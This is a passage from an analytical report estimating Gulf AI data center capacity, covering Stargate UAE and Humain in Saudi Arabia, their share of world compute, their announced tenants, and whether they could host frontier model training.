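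These are shares of power. The Gulf's share of computing would be somewhat higher, since all its chips would be fairly new and the world total includes older, less efficient ones. The gap between the two measures is clearest for China, whose current share Europe 2031 puts at 11.5 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100e.

### Low, middle and high cases for 2028 and 2030

The cases below add Saudi capacity and use the same world totals of 209 GW at the end of 2028 and 370 GW at the end of 2030. Gulf capacities are estimates of the IT power that will be in operation, not of what companies have announced.

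| Case | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Share of world AI power |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028, low | 200 MW | 150 MW | 0.2% |
| End of 2028, middle | 600 MW | 300 MW | 0.6% |
| End of 2028, high | 1 GW | 1 GW | 1.3% |
| End of 2030, low | 1 GW | 450 MW | 0.5% |
| End of 2030, middle | 2 GW | 1 GW | 1.1% |
| End of 2030, high | 5 GW | 3 GW | 3.0% |

For 2028, the low case includes only Stargate UAE's first two buildings, a first 50 MW for Humain and the 100 MW at Oxagon. In the middle case, four of the eight remaining Stargate UAE buildings have opened and Humain has finished some of its other projects. The high case requires all of Stargate UAE and a Saudi buildout several times faster than the kingdom has managed so far.

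The low case for 2030 includes a completed Stargate UAE and the three Humain projects with known contracts or tenders. The middle case adds a quarter of the other 4 GW planned for the UAE campus. It also gives Humain 1 GW, about what it would have if it had kept to its original pace of 50 MW a quarter. In the high case, the entire campus is complete and Humain meets its newest target. This requires global investors to have stayed confident in these projects despite Iran's attacks, as the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues they have. It also requires the UAE to build 4 GW at sites it may not have chosen yet.

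A separate calculation in H100e gives nearly the same result for 2028. At Epoch AI's rates for Stargate UAE, the middle case comes to about 1.8 million H100e, or 0.7 percent of the 273 million that would be running worldwide. The calculation is not reliable for 2030. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year for another two years, the world's stock would exceed 2 billion H100e, which would fit into 370 GW only if each watt did more than three times as much computing as in 2028. Either chips would have to improve very quickly or sales growth would have to slow well before 2030.

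The 2030 figures are the least certain. If "by 2031" in Europe 2031 means the end of 2031, the world total at the end of 2030 would be about 296 GW, and every 2030 share would rise by a quarter. If the world total were only 250 GW, the Gulf's share would be 1.7 percent in the middle case and 4.5 percent in the high case. The cases also leave out Qatar and the other Gulf states, and data centers that Microsoft and Amazon run for themselves. Another 500 MW of those data centers would add about 0.2 percentage points to the 2030 share.

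If the world total is 370 GW, reaching You's 10 percent would take about 26 GW of IT power, more than twice the combined capacity announced for the UAE campus and Humain.

Chips may hold the Gulf back more than land or electricity. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the buildout. While that lasts, chips that go to Abu Dhabi are unavailable to data centers in places like Texas, so more capacity in the Gulf changes where the world's compute is without adding to the total. Reaching the high case would mean outbidding other buyers, including the American companies that are supposed to be the campus's tenants.

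### Comparison with American sites

All figures in this table are projections by Epoch AI. The late-2028 figures for Shackelford County and New Mexico come from *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026), and the others come from the June list.

| Site | In the second half of 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 0.25 million H100e (December) | 2.0 million (January 2028) |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.1 million (July) | Not listed |
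| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1.0 million (November) | Not listed |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 1.0 million (November) | 3.5 million (November 2027) |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 0 | 3.7 million (January 2028) |
| Stargate Shackelford County, Texas | 0 | 4.2 million (late 2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | 0 | 4.6 million (late 2028) |

Stargate UAE's first 200 MW would be about a quarter the size of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI still called the world's largest AI data center in November 2026. It would rank around fourteenth on the June list. It also wouldn't be the largest outside the United States, since Epoch AI projected that the Nusajaya site in Malaysia would have 490,000 H100e by October.

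If Stargate UAE's full gigawatt opened in January 2028, it would be roughly level with Google's Goodnight site and behind only Hyperion and Cedar Rapids among the sites with projections for that date. Five American Stargate sites, each with at least 2.5 million H100e, are due to be finished by the end of that year. If Stargate UAE also opened then, newer chips might bring it to about 2.6 million H100e, but it would rank sixth or seventh. The American sites could be late too, and most had got no further than foundations in April 2026.

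The Stargate site in New Mexico is the closest comparison to Stargate UAE because it has the same customer and a similar starting date. Its construction began in the last quarter of 2025, about when work on Stargate UAE's other eight buildings would start in Epoch AI's optimistic case. The New Mexico site is designed for 2.2 GW of facility power, compared with about 1.4 GW for Stargate UAE if the latter's planned gigawatt is IT power. New Mexico is one of seven American Stargate sites, which together should have about 20 million H100e. Stargate UAE's gigawatt would add about a tenth to that total.

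### Location, owner and user

The percentages so far are shares by location, the relevant measure for power supply, military risk and which government physically controls the buildings. Counting by owner or user can give very different shares for the same chips.

G42 will probably own Stargate UAE's chips and OpenAI will use them, so they count toward the Emirati share by location and owner, but toward the American share by user. Microsoft's chips in the UAE count as Emirati only by location. The chips in Humain's planned data center for xAI would have an American user, and their owner depends on the contract.

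Gulf companies also use chips abroad. Epoch AI lists G42, along with Anthropic, as a user of Lake Mariner, an American site projected to hold 270,000 H100e by the end of October 2026, slightly more than Stargate UAE's first phase. It isn't clear how much of the site G42 uses. If the UAE's promised matching investment left G42 owning as many chips in the United States as in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati share of world compute would be twice as large when counted by owner as when counted by location.

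Shares of the world's AI compute by owner do not show where the chips are. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, almost the same as the 72 percent located in the United States. The similarity is a coincidence, since these companies have data centers abroad and other companies own chips in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore treats location as a separate question.

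Stargate UAE matters more to OpenAI than its share of the world's AI compute suggests. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to have around four times as much a year later. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be nearly 4 percent of that expected total. OpenAI has also forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW of facility power, the full gigawatt of IT power in Abu Dhabi would equal about 12 percent of it, compared with 1 to 2 percent of the world's AI compute.

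## Who has rented the capacity, and for what

xAI is the only leading American lab with an announced plan to train models in the Gulf, and by early December 2026 its 500 MW Saudi site had no public start date. OpenAI already runs finished models for customers in the UAE but has not announced any training there. Most of the other customers are cloud companies, which rent chips to clients who could use them for either purpose.

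The capacities in this table are announced figures. The companies have not published their contracts, so the status column is based on press releases and news reports.

| Customer | Capacity | Start | Status | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Stargate UAE | 1 GW, of which 200 MW comes first | First 200 MW due in 2026 | Partnership; terms not public | Inference |
| Microsoft, UAE | 200 MW expansion | First part due by the end of 2026 | Announced with G42; terms not public | Inference |
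| xAI, Saudi Arabia | More than 500 MW | No date | Framework agreement | Training and inference |
| Amazon, Riyadh | Up to 150,000 chips, or about 330 MW | No firm date | Announced plan | Training and inference |
| Together AI, Saudi Arabia | 250 MW | First chips due in November 2026, the rest in 2027 | Partnership with shared revenue | Training and inference |
| Nebius, Oxagon | Up to 50 MW | In phases from late 2027 | Preliminary agreement | Not stated |
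| Unnamed American customer, Saudi Arabia | 50 MW | June 2027 | Awaiting final agreement | Not stated |
| Humain's own cloud | 34 MW more | Late 2026 to August 2027 | 20 MW awaiting final agreement | Model development and inference |

The Saudi rows total about 1.2 GW if none overlap, or 40 percent of Humain's newest target for 2030. Construction has clearly started on only 100 MW.

### OpenAI and Microsoft in the UAE

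OpenAI's May 2025 announcement of Stargate UAE was mostly about people using its products. It said the UAE would become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide, and that OpenAI's tools would be used in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport. It did not name training as a purpose of the Abu Dhabi site, although the phrase it used for Stargate as a whole, "frontier-scale compute capacity", could include training.

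OpenAI has since begun to offer inference inside the UAE. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, the UAE is one of three regions, with the United States and Europe, where eligible business and education customers can have their requests processed only on local chips. The GPT-5.6 family is now available there. At launch, the only model was GPT-5.2, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.

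It isn't clear which building these chips are in. Stargate UAE was starting to come online in phases, according to a tbreak report that cited Middle East AI News. But Epoch AI still listed the site's operating capacity as zero in November 2026, though it had no recent satellite image. The chips could be in a small early phase that Epoch AI missed, or in another Emirati data center.

OpenAI's newest Emirati customers also want finished models. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI signed on 2 November. In one, a pilot that runs on chips in the UAE, Abu Dhabi officials use OpenAI's models to check permit and certificate applications against government rules, starting with food imports. Mubadala will use the models to analyse investments, and the G42 subsidiary Inception42 has agreed to bring them to government,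 businesses and schools for five years. The Inception42 agreement shows a lasting commitment to selling inference in the country. The computing power involved has not been made public for any of the four agreements, but a permit-checking pilot would need only a tiny part of 200 MW.

G42 also hopes to sell to foreign users. In October its chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible Emirati export and linked the idea to the campus, EconoTimes reported. Exporting AI services mostly means running models for people abroad. The redesigned campus may also serve military users, since Stan mentions proposals to put sensitive military workloads inside mountains. It isn't clear whose workloads these would be or whether they would include training.

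In November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced a 200 MW expansion of data center capacity in the UAE, which Khazna would build. This project is separate from the first phase of Stargate UAE, which has a similar capacity but a different customer. Microsoft said at the time that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself, which is inference. Its September 2025 licences cover chips for only about 17 MW, but it no longer needs a licence to bring in more.

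Khazna had probably not started building most of Microsoft's 200 MW by November 2026, since it seemed to have only about 80 MW under construction apart from Stargate UAE and the Ajman site.

### xAI's plan to train in Saudi Arabia

The clearest evidence for frontier training in the Gulf is a November 2025 press release in which HUMAIN said that its data center for xAI, the developer of Grok, would support "the training of future Grok models" and also be used for inference. Analytics India Magazine also described the purpose as training and scaling frontier models. It called the deal a framework agreement, which usually sets general terms and leaves orders to later contracts, so xAI may not be obliged to rent anything close to 500 MW.

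The setting also encouraged large promises. Musk announced the plan alongside Nvidia's chief executive at an investment forum in Washington where Trump and the Saudi crown prince were due to speak, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

If the 500 MW is IT power, it would support about 630,000 H100e at the rate Epoch AI uses for Stargate UAE's first phase. That is more than half of what Epoch AI projected for xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee in July 2026, so the Saudi site could add substantially to xAI's training capacity. But the partners planned to begin with the 18,000 GB300s in Humain's first Nvidia order, which are equivalent to about 45,000 H100e, or 4 percent of Colossus 2.

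xAI may also have less need for the site than it did in 2025. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as saying that the company had moved its training to Colossus 2 and was therefore willing to lease the older Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A company that can rent out a whole American data center has little reason to hurry a Saudi one. It could still want the capacity later, for larger models.

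The French company Mistral AI plans to work with Humain to develop frontier models that perform well in Arabic, in a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros. However, Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* commits the company only to "explore" using Humain's data centers for local computing needs, so the models could be trained in Europe.

Luma AI, an American developer of video models, announced in November 2025 that it would use a planned 2 GW cluster in Saudi Arabia to build its models. Humain was leading a $900 million investment in Luma at the time, so Luma was not choosing the site as an independent customer. The cluster would also have been larger than Humain's entire 1.9 GW target for 2030. The announcement is better evidence of what both companies hoped for than of capacity Luma has rented.

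### Cloud companies that could do either

Amazon plans to install and manage up to 150,000 AI chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) lists both training and inference as uses. At 2.2 kW per chip, 150,000 chips would need about 330 MW of IT power.

Amazon is closer to opening an ordinary cloud region, or group of data centers, in Saudi Arabia than it is to opening the AI Zone. It announced the region in March 2024, before Humain existed. ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) puts the investment at $5.3 billion and the opening in December 2026. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) also reported that the region was ready to launch in 2026. Customers will be able to keep their data in the country and get fast responses, which matter more for inference than for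 training. The region's opening won't mean that the AI Zone is ready.

Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out chips and runs open-source models for other businesses, has the most detailed deal. On 31 August 2026, it and Humain announced a new 250 MW Saudi data center for "inference and training workloads". Humain would supply 120,000 chips, according to Techstrong.it, with the first 7,000 due by November and the rest in 2027. The first batch would use about 15 MW. Humain's only licence with a published size allows less than a third of the 120,000 chips.

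Together AI will pay Humain a share of its revenue from the chips. Unless the contract also guarantees a minimum payment, Humain will earn little if customers don't come, so the deal is weaker evidence of demand than a fixed rent would be. The companies expect more than $5 billion in annualized revenue in the first year, or about $4.80 per hour for each of the 120,000 chips, averaged over every hour of the year. The Carnegie model's assumptions imply $7, so Together AI seems to expect lower prices or more idle chips than the model assumes.

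The number 250 MW appears in several of Humain's plans, and some of them may refer to the same capacity:

- Together AI's data center is 250 MW.
- The next phase of Humain's venture with AMD and Cisco is up to 250 MW, with the first capacity due in the second half of 2027, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*.
- Humain expects its sites in Riyadh and Dammam to reach a combined 250 MW by early 2027, according to Techstrong.it.
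- The Al Moammar construction contract is for 250 MW after its expansion.

Fierce Network describes the AMD phase and the Together AI deal as separate. The AMD venture rents out chips for training and inference to customers it hasn't named. The other two figures could refer to construction for either deal.

In October 2026, Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW of the 100 MW that Humain and DataVolt are now building at Oxagon. The site is due to open in phases from the last quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius's clients could use the chips for training or inference.

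### Humain's 84 MW expansion

Humain's October 2026 plan to add up to 84 MW has two phases. According to EconoTimes, the first is 14 MW with about 6,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, and the second is 70 MW with about 21,000 Vera Rubin chips. An unnamed American customer would get 50 MW of the second phase, or about 15,000 chips, by June 2027, and Humain's own cloud would get the other 20 MW in July or August. Both parts of the second phase still need final agreements, and Humain has not disclosed what the American customer would use its chips for.

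Much of the October plan was probably not new. *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA powered AI cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Sharikat Mubasher, 2026) reports that Humain's cloud had 1.1 MW in operation around the start of September, with more than 90 percent of it in use, and was due to grow to 35.1 MW by 2027. The 34 MW increase equals the 14 MW first phase plus the cloud's 20 MW in the October plan. Unless this is a coincidence, only the 50 MW for the American customer was new in October. Even that may not be additional demand, because the customer could be a company already in the table, such as Together AI or xAI.

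The only operating capacity Humain has published for its cloud is 1.1 MW, enough for about 500 GB300s. High use of so few chips shows that local demand exists, but not that it would fill hundreds of megawatts. Customers can use the cloud for everything from developing models to running them.

### Why few labs have agreed to train there

Marks argues that American frontier labs have committed most of their training compute through 2027 in long-term deals with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the chip designer Broadcom, leaving only marginal training runs for other suppliers.

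Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that OpenAI signed a lease in August with an American developer for ten times the full capacity of Stargate UAE. Abu Dhabi is therefore a small part of the company's plans, though the lease doesn't show how much of the leased capacity OpenAI will use for training.

Marks considers the law a harder problem than price. A lab that trained a model in Saudi Arabia would create its most valuable asset, the weights, under laws not written for them. The kingdom's Personal Data Protection Law has rules about keeping data in the country, but they were meant for personal data. Marks asks whose law would govern the weights, and whether Riyadh could block an American demand to disclose a model trained on Saudi soil. A future US administration might also be less friendly to Gulf AI projects. According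 to Marks, this uncertainty partly explains why announced training partnerships are "thin" and the volume of inference contracts is much larger.

The announced deals support the first part of that comparison better than the second. xAI is the only leading American lab with a stated plan to train in the Gulf, so there are few frontier training partnerships. But Marks gives no volumes for inference contracts, and about nine-tenths of the Saudi capacity in the table belongs to deals that name both training and inference. Customers of Amazon and Together AI may mostly run inference, with some training of smaller models, but the announcements don't show that yet.

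The labs' existing commitments are also a weaker obstacle than they seem. Little of the planned Gulf capacity is likely to open before 2028, and the period Marks describes will be over by then. A lab committed to Microsoft or Amazon could also still use computing power in the region, since both companies have data centers there.

The legal risk is likely to last longer, but it also affects inference, because running a model requires loading its weights onto local chips. OpenAI already does this in the UAE with the GPT-5.6 family, so it evidently found the risk acceptable for models it had already released. Training would expose more, including unreleased weights, training data and methods. Marks is also writing mainly about Saudi Arabia, so OpenAI's choice in the UAE doesn't show that a lab would accept the same risk under Saudi law.

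The difficulty of building data centers in the United States could push some work toward the Gulf. Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Prakash, cited cancelled American projects and local moratoriums on data centers as reasons for the company's Saudi deal, according to Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop*. If American sites become much harder to build, frontier labs might accept legal risks they now avoid.

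Marks thinks Chinese labs, which are short of chips, would be the most natural customers for spare Gulf capacity. Humain has said it will not build on Chinese technology, but renting American chips to Chinese companies would not break that promise. Washington could later make Humain drop such customers as a condition of getting more chips.

### Models that Gulf institutions trained

Gulf institutions have developed several well-known models, but they often used machines in other countries or started from models that foreign companies had trained.

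The largest early example is Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released in 2023. Its developers reported using up to 4,096 A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, equal to about 1,300 H100e. They trained the model, which has 180 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 3.5 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. A standard approximation gives the amount of computation:

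training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, running at 30 percent of its maximum 8-bit speed, could do that many in about seven hours. Falcon shows that Abu Dhabi has people who can train large models, but it was a far smaller job than the new campus could handle.

Jais, an Arabic and English model from 2023, took less than 1 percent as much computation. G42's AI company Inception developed it with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the American chipmaker Cerebras. The first version had 13 billion parameters. The developers trained it on 395 billion tokens using Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that Cerebras built for G42 in Santa Clara, California.

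MBZUAI and G42 made K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model, by further training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had already done the pretraining, which usually takes most of the computation for a model of this kind.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority similarly built some early versions of ALLaM, an Arabic and English model family that Humain now develops, by continuing to train Meta's Llama 2 models with more Arabic text. In August 2026, HUMAIN (2026) announced a collaboration with Microsoft that would initially bring ALLaM to Microsoft's AI platform and have engineers from both companies help customers adopt AI. Neither part involves Microsoft renting Saudi data centers.

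These models are therefore weak evidence of how the new campuses will be used. Gulf developers have been willing to train wherever suitable chips were available, and their own projects would use only a small part of the planned capacity unless those projects grew much larger.

### What the contracts cannot show

A site's first use may not last long. A tenant can move the same chips from training to inference without signing a new contract, and the site's user can also change quickly. xAI used Colossus 1 for training, then leased it to Anthropic, a direct competitor. According to Willison, Musk also reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

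Contracts with cloud companies reveal even less, because the companies that use the chips may never be named publicly. A frontier lab could rent a large block of capacity from Amazon, Together AI or Nebius, and the public record would show only the cloud company's name.

The choice of hardware can be better evidence of how capacity will be used than a press release. Humain aims to install 200 MW of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 systems, starting in 2026, to provide inference services in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm. Qualcomm designed these systems for inference, so they are poorly suited to pretraining, but they could do the inference part of reinforcement learning.

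## Whether the sites could host frontier training

Stargate UAE's first 200 MW could complete a training run as large as any on public record in about a month. It would still be too small for the biggest runs of 2027, because the largest American site already has more than four times as much computing power. The full gigawatt would be large enough to compete for frontier runs if it opened in January 2028, but each month of delay would make it less competitive. Smaller sites can also contribute to frontier training, mainly by running reinforcement learning and research experiments.

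### What a frontier run needs

A frontier run needs many current chips, and power alone is a poor guide to how many a site has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100 equivalents, because its Chinese chips compute much less per watt. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW would have three times as much compute with only slightly more power.

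The chips also need fast links. No single chip has enough memory for a frontier model, so developers split the model across the chips in a rack, which exchange partial results many times in each training step. A GB300 can exchange up to 1.8 terabytes a second with the other chips in its rack. Developers also run many copies of the model, each on different text. At the end of each step, the copies average their calculated changes to the weights, so one slow copy delays the whole site.

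Finally, the site has to keep running for months. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a site with 100,000 chips would have a failure every 26 minutes. The training program therefore saves its progress regularly, and engineers keep spare servers ready. Power demand can also swing by many megawatts within seconds, because all the chips compute and pause together.

War is a bigger problem for training than for inference. If an attack cut the power in Abu Dhabi for two weeks, an operator could send users' requests to data centers elsewhere, if those had spare capacity. A training run that filled the site would have to stop or move to another site of similar size. The developer would keep the work already done if it had saved a copy abroad.

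### How much training 200 MW could do

The amount of training a site can do depends on its computing power, the length of the run and the utilization, which is the share of the chips' maximum speed that goes into useful calculations:

training operations = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × seconds × utilization

Large runs often reach a utilization of 30 to 40 percent. At 40 percent, Stargate UAE's first 253,000 H100e could perform this many operations in 100 days:

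253,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷

According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The Abu Dhabi site could perform that many operations in 29 days. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and leading labs rarely disclose how much computation they use, so some newer models have probably used more.

The table applies the same formula to other sites, using 100 days and 40 percent throughout. The 100 MW site is the hypothetical one in the Carnegie model.

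| Site | Status | H100e | Operations in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's 100 MW site | Hypothetical | 126,000 | 0.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 times |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Projected for December 2026 | 253,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 times |
| xAI in Saudi Arabia, 500 MW | Announced, no date | 630,000 | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 9 times |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Operational in August 2026 | 1.1 million | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 15 times |
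| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | Projected for January 2028 | 2.0 million | 14 × 10²⁷ | 28 times |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Projected for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 25 × 10²⁷ | 51 times |

The estimate for the first 200 MW could be too high for three reasons. It falls to 1.3 × 10²⁷ at 30 percent utilization, to 1.2 × 10²⁷ if the 200 MW is facility power, and to 0.9 × 10²⁷ if the developer uses 16-bit numbers, which these chips process at half the speed. The total would be lower than Grok 4's only if all three applied. Even the 35,000 chips that the US government licensed for G42 in November 2025 could exceed Grok 4's total in 100 days.

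### How the frontier has moved

According to the Carnegie paper, 100 MW is large but no longer enough for frontier training. This is a judgment about size relative to competitors, because by the formula above a 100 MW site could still do a larger run than Grok 4's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that AI data centers first reached 100 MW in mid-2024 and that the largest had about 1 GW by March 2026. By that standard, 200 MW is not frontier scale either, and a gigawatt in 2028 would match what the leaders had about two years earlier.

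The largest site today is Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated that the site had 1.11 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power in August, and projected 1.82 million H100e by February 2027. The estimate is unusually well supported because a stock-market filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent company, lists the chips. The site's first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and was running by October 2025. Stargate UAE's first phase would be slightly smaller than that cluster and would open more than a year later.

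Rankings of the largest sites change quickly. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW. A newer Epoch AI list puts Colossus 2 ahead again, with 1,246 MW. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be about a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity.

But a single training run rarely gets a whole site. xAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. How they divide it isn't public, but an equal split would give each about 370,000 H100e, only 1.5 times as much as Stargate UAE's first phase, which has a single known user.

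Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. If the largest runs have kept that pace since Grok 4, a run finishing in March 2027 would take about 7 × 10²⁷ operations. A 100-day run in Abu Dhabi starting in December 2026 could perform about a quarter of those operations. The share would be a third if runs grew fourfold a year and a sixth if they grew sixfold.

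Whether the full gigawatt could host a frontier run depends heavily on the date. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if trends continued. Stargate UAE's 2.02 million would be four-fifths of that. But the full gigawatt is due in January 2028, and a 100-day run that began then would end in April. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest by April would be three times what the site could do. Most of the difference between these results comes from the five months between November 2027 and April 2028, when the largest run would about double in size. Newer chips would make up for part of a delay, and the trend may slow.

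### OpenAI's other sites

OpenAI has better sites than Abu Dhabi for a large training run in 2027. According to Epoch AI, all seven American Stargate sites will serve OpenAI's workloads. The Abilene site already had about 500,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026, twice what Abu Dhabi's first phase would have. OpenAI also shares a Microsoft site in Atlanta that was due to reach 740,000 in June.

The full gigawatt would compare much better if it were finished on time. On Epoch AI's June list of large data centers, no site known to serve OpenAI was projected to have more computing power than Stargate UAE in January 2028. But this lead would be short, because Microsoft's Wisconsin site, which OpenAI also uses, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, and several larger Stargate sites are due by the end of that year. Construction in Abu Dhabi suggests that the full gigawatt will be ready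 in mid-2028 at the earliest, so Stargate UAE will probably never be OpenAI's largest site unless the American projects are delayed too.

### Training across several data centers

A developer can also combine sites that are each too small for a training run. In the simplest version, each site holds at least one full copy of the model and trains it on different text. Chips that share a copy are in the same building, so the sites only need to exchange changes to the weights.

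Those changes are still a lot of data. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights and each change takes up two bytes. Each of two sites would have to send the other 4 terabytes per step. If the transfer could take 10 seconds while the chips kept working, the link would need to carry 3.2 terabits a second in each direction. If it had to finish in one second, the link would need to carry 32 terabits a second. A model with five times as many weights would need five times the capacity.

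When training is split across sites, the capacity of the links between them matters more than the distance. Light in optical fiber covers 200 km in about a millisecond, so a signal between two Emirati sites would arrive almost at once. A signal from Abu Dhabi to Texas would take at least 65 milliseconds, which is still a small part of a 10-second training step. But a pair of fibers on land can carry tens of terabits a second, while a link to Texas would have to use undersea cables, where capacity is scarcer and much more expensive. Training across several sites in the UAE therefore looks far more practical than training across Abu Dhabi and Texas.

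Because of this, splitting the campus across several sites would be less of an obstacle to training. Sites linked by dedicated fiber could still train one model together, and an attack on one site wouldn't necessarily stop the run. But they would need that fiber, and the plans reported so far don't mention it.

Developers can also reduce the traffic by having the sites exchange changes less often. If the sites in the example did so every 100 steps, the average traffic would fall from 3.2 terabits to 32 gigabits a second. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

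There is little evidence that training across several campuses works at the largest scale. According to Epoch AI, clusters that span several campuses are uncommon, though developers have demonstrated them below frontier scale. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by a data center services company, describes the most ambitious example, a Chinese network that connects 40 cities and reportedly reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure is self-reported and hard to interpret without knowing the workload, because a small model's changes are easy to transmit.

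Developers may soon have stronger reasons to spread training runs across several sites. The largest single site has grown about 3.3 times a year since August 2024, more slowly than training runs, which have grown fivefold a year. Longer runs have made up part of the difference. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training since 2018 to them, and thinks they could stop adding to growth after 2027. Developers could then build bigger clusters or train across several at once. Training across several would make Gulf sites more useful for frontier models even if none of the sites were among the largest.

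### Reinforcement learning at a distance

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because a remote site that generates attempts only needs an updated copy of the model from time to time and doesn't have to exchange data with the main cluster at every step.

The same 2-trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes at one byte per weight. Sending a new copy to Abu Dhabi every hour would take an average of 4.4 gigabits a second, about 1/700 of the 3.2 terabits a second in the pretraining example. Traffic in the other direction is also small, since a billion tokens of plain text come to about 4 gigabytes.

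The main drawback is that the remote chips work with slightly old weights. Attempts by an hour-old version of the model are less useful for improving the current one, especially when the model is changing quickly. Sending a new copy every five minutes would reduce the problem and require about 53 gigabits a second of bandwidth, still far less than pretraining needs.

Attempts are also independent, so a failed rack loses only the attempts it was working on. This makes the work better suited than pretraining to a site in a war zone. However, generating text often uses a smaller share of a chip's maximum speed than pretraining does, because the chip spends much of its time reading weights from memory. The estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations calculated above would therefore be too high for this kind of work.

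To use Abu Dhabi this way, OpenAI would have to send unreleased versions of its models there many times a day. The company has not said whether it would accept that risk.

### How labs divide their compute

Large training runs use a small part of a lab's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024.

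Anthropic's spending followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates, based on news reports, that the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025, so R&D made up about 60 percent of the total.

Most R&D compute goes to experiments rather than the final runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimates that final runs used roughly a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The rest went to work such as testing new methods on smaller models and doing training runs that never led to a product.

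These shares give another estimate of how large a site OpenAI needs for a final run. The company had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If half went to R&D and a tenth of that to final runs, the final runs used an average of 87,000 H100e over a year. Doing the same amount of computing in 100 days would take about 320,000 H100e, somewhat more than the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. If it did the same in 2026, a final run would need nearly 1.3 million H100e. The first 200 MW would then provide about a fifth of that, close to the quarter implied by the growth of training runs.

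This is a rough check, because the one-tenth figure is from 2024 and OpenAI may have released several models in a year. But it also shows that experiments, which are neither frontier training runs nor inference, use a lot of compute. Most are much smaller than final runs, and many can run side by side on 200 MW. Epoch AI says that a lab with 1 million H100e could do dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at the same time. A quarter of that compute would be enough for at least six. If OpenAI moved some of its experiments to Abu Dhabi, the site would support frontier development even if it never hosted a frontier run.

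### Switching chips between training and inference

A campus that only runs finished models can still matter strategically, because its chips could later train models, and anyone who serves a frontier model from the campus has to store the model's weights there.

In Carnegie's financial model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that new chips start with training, which keeps them almost fully busy, and later move to inference, with average utilization of 70 percent over the chips' life. The reverse move is less natural, because by then newer chips are usually available elsewhere. It is still possible but requires the tenant's consent, a suitable network and enough idle chips.

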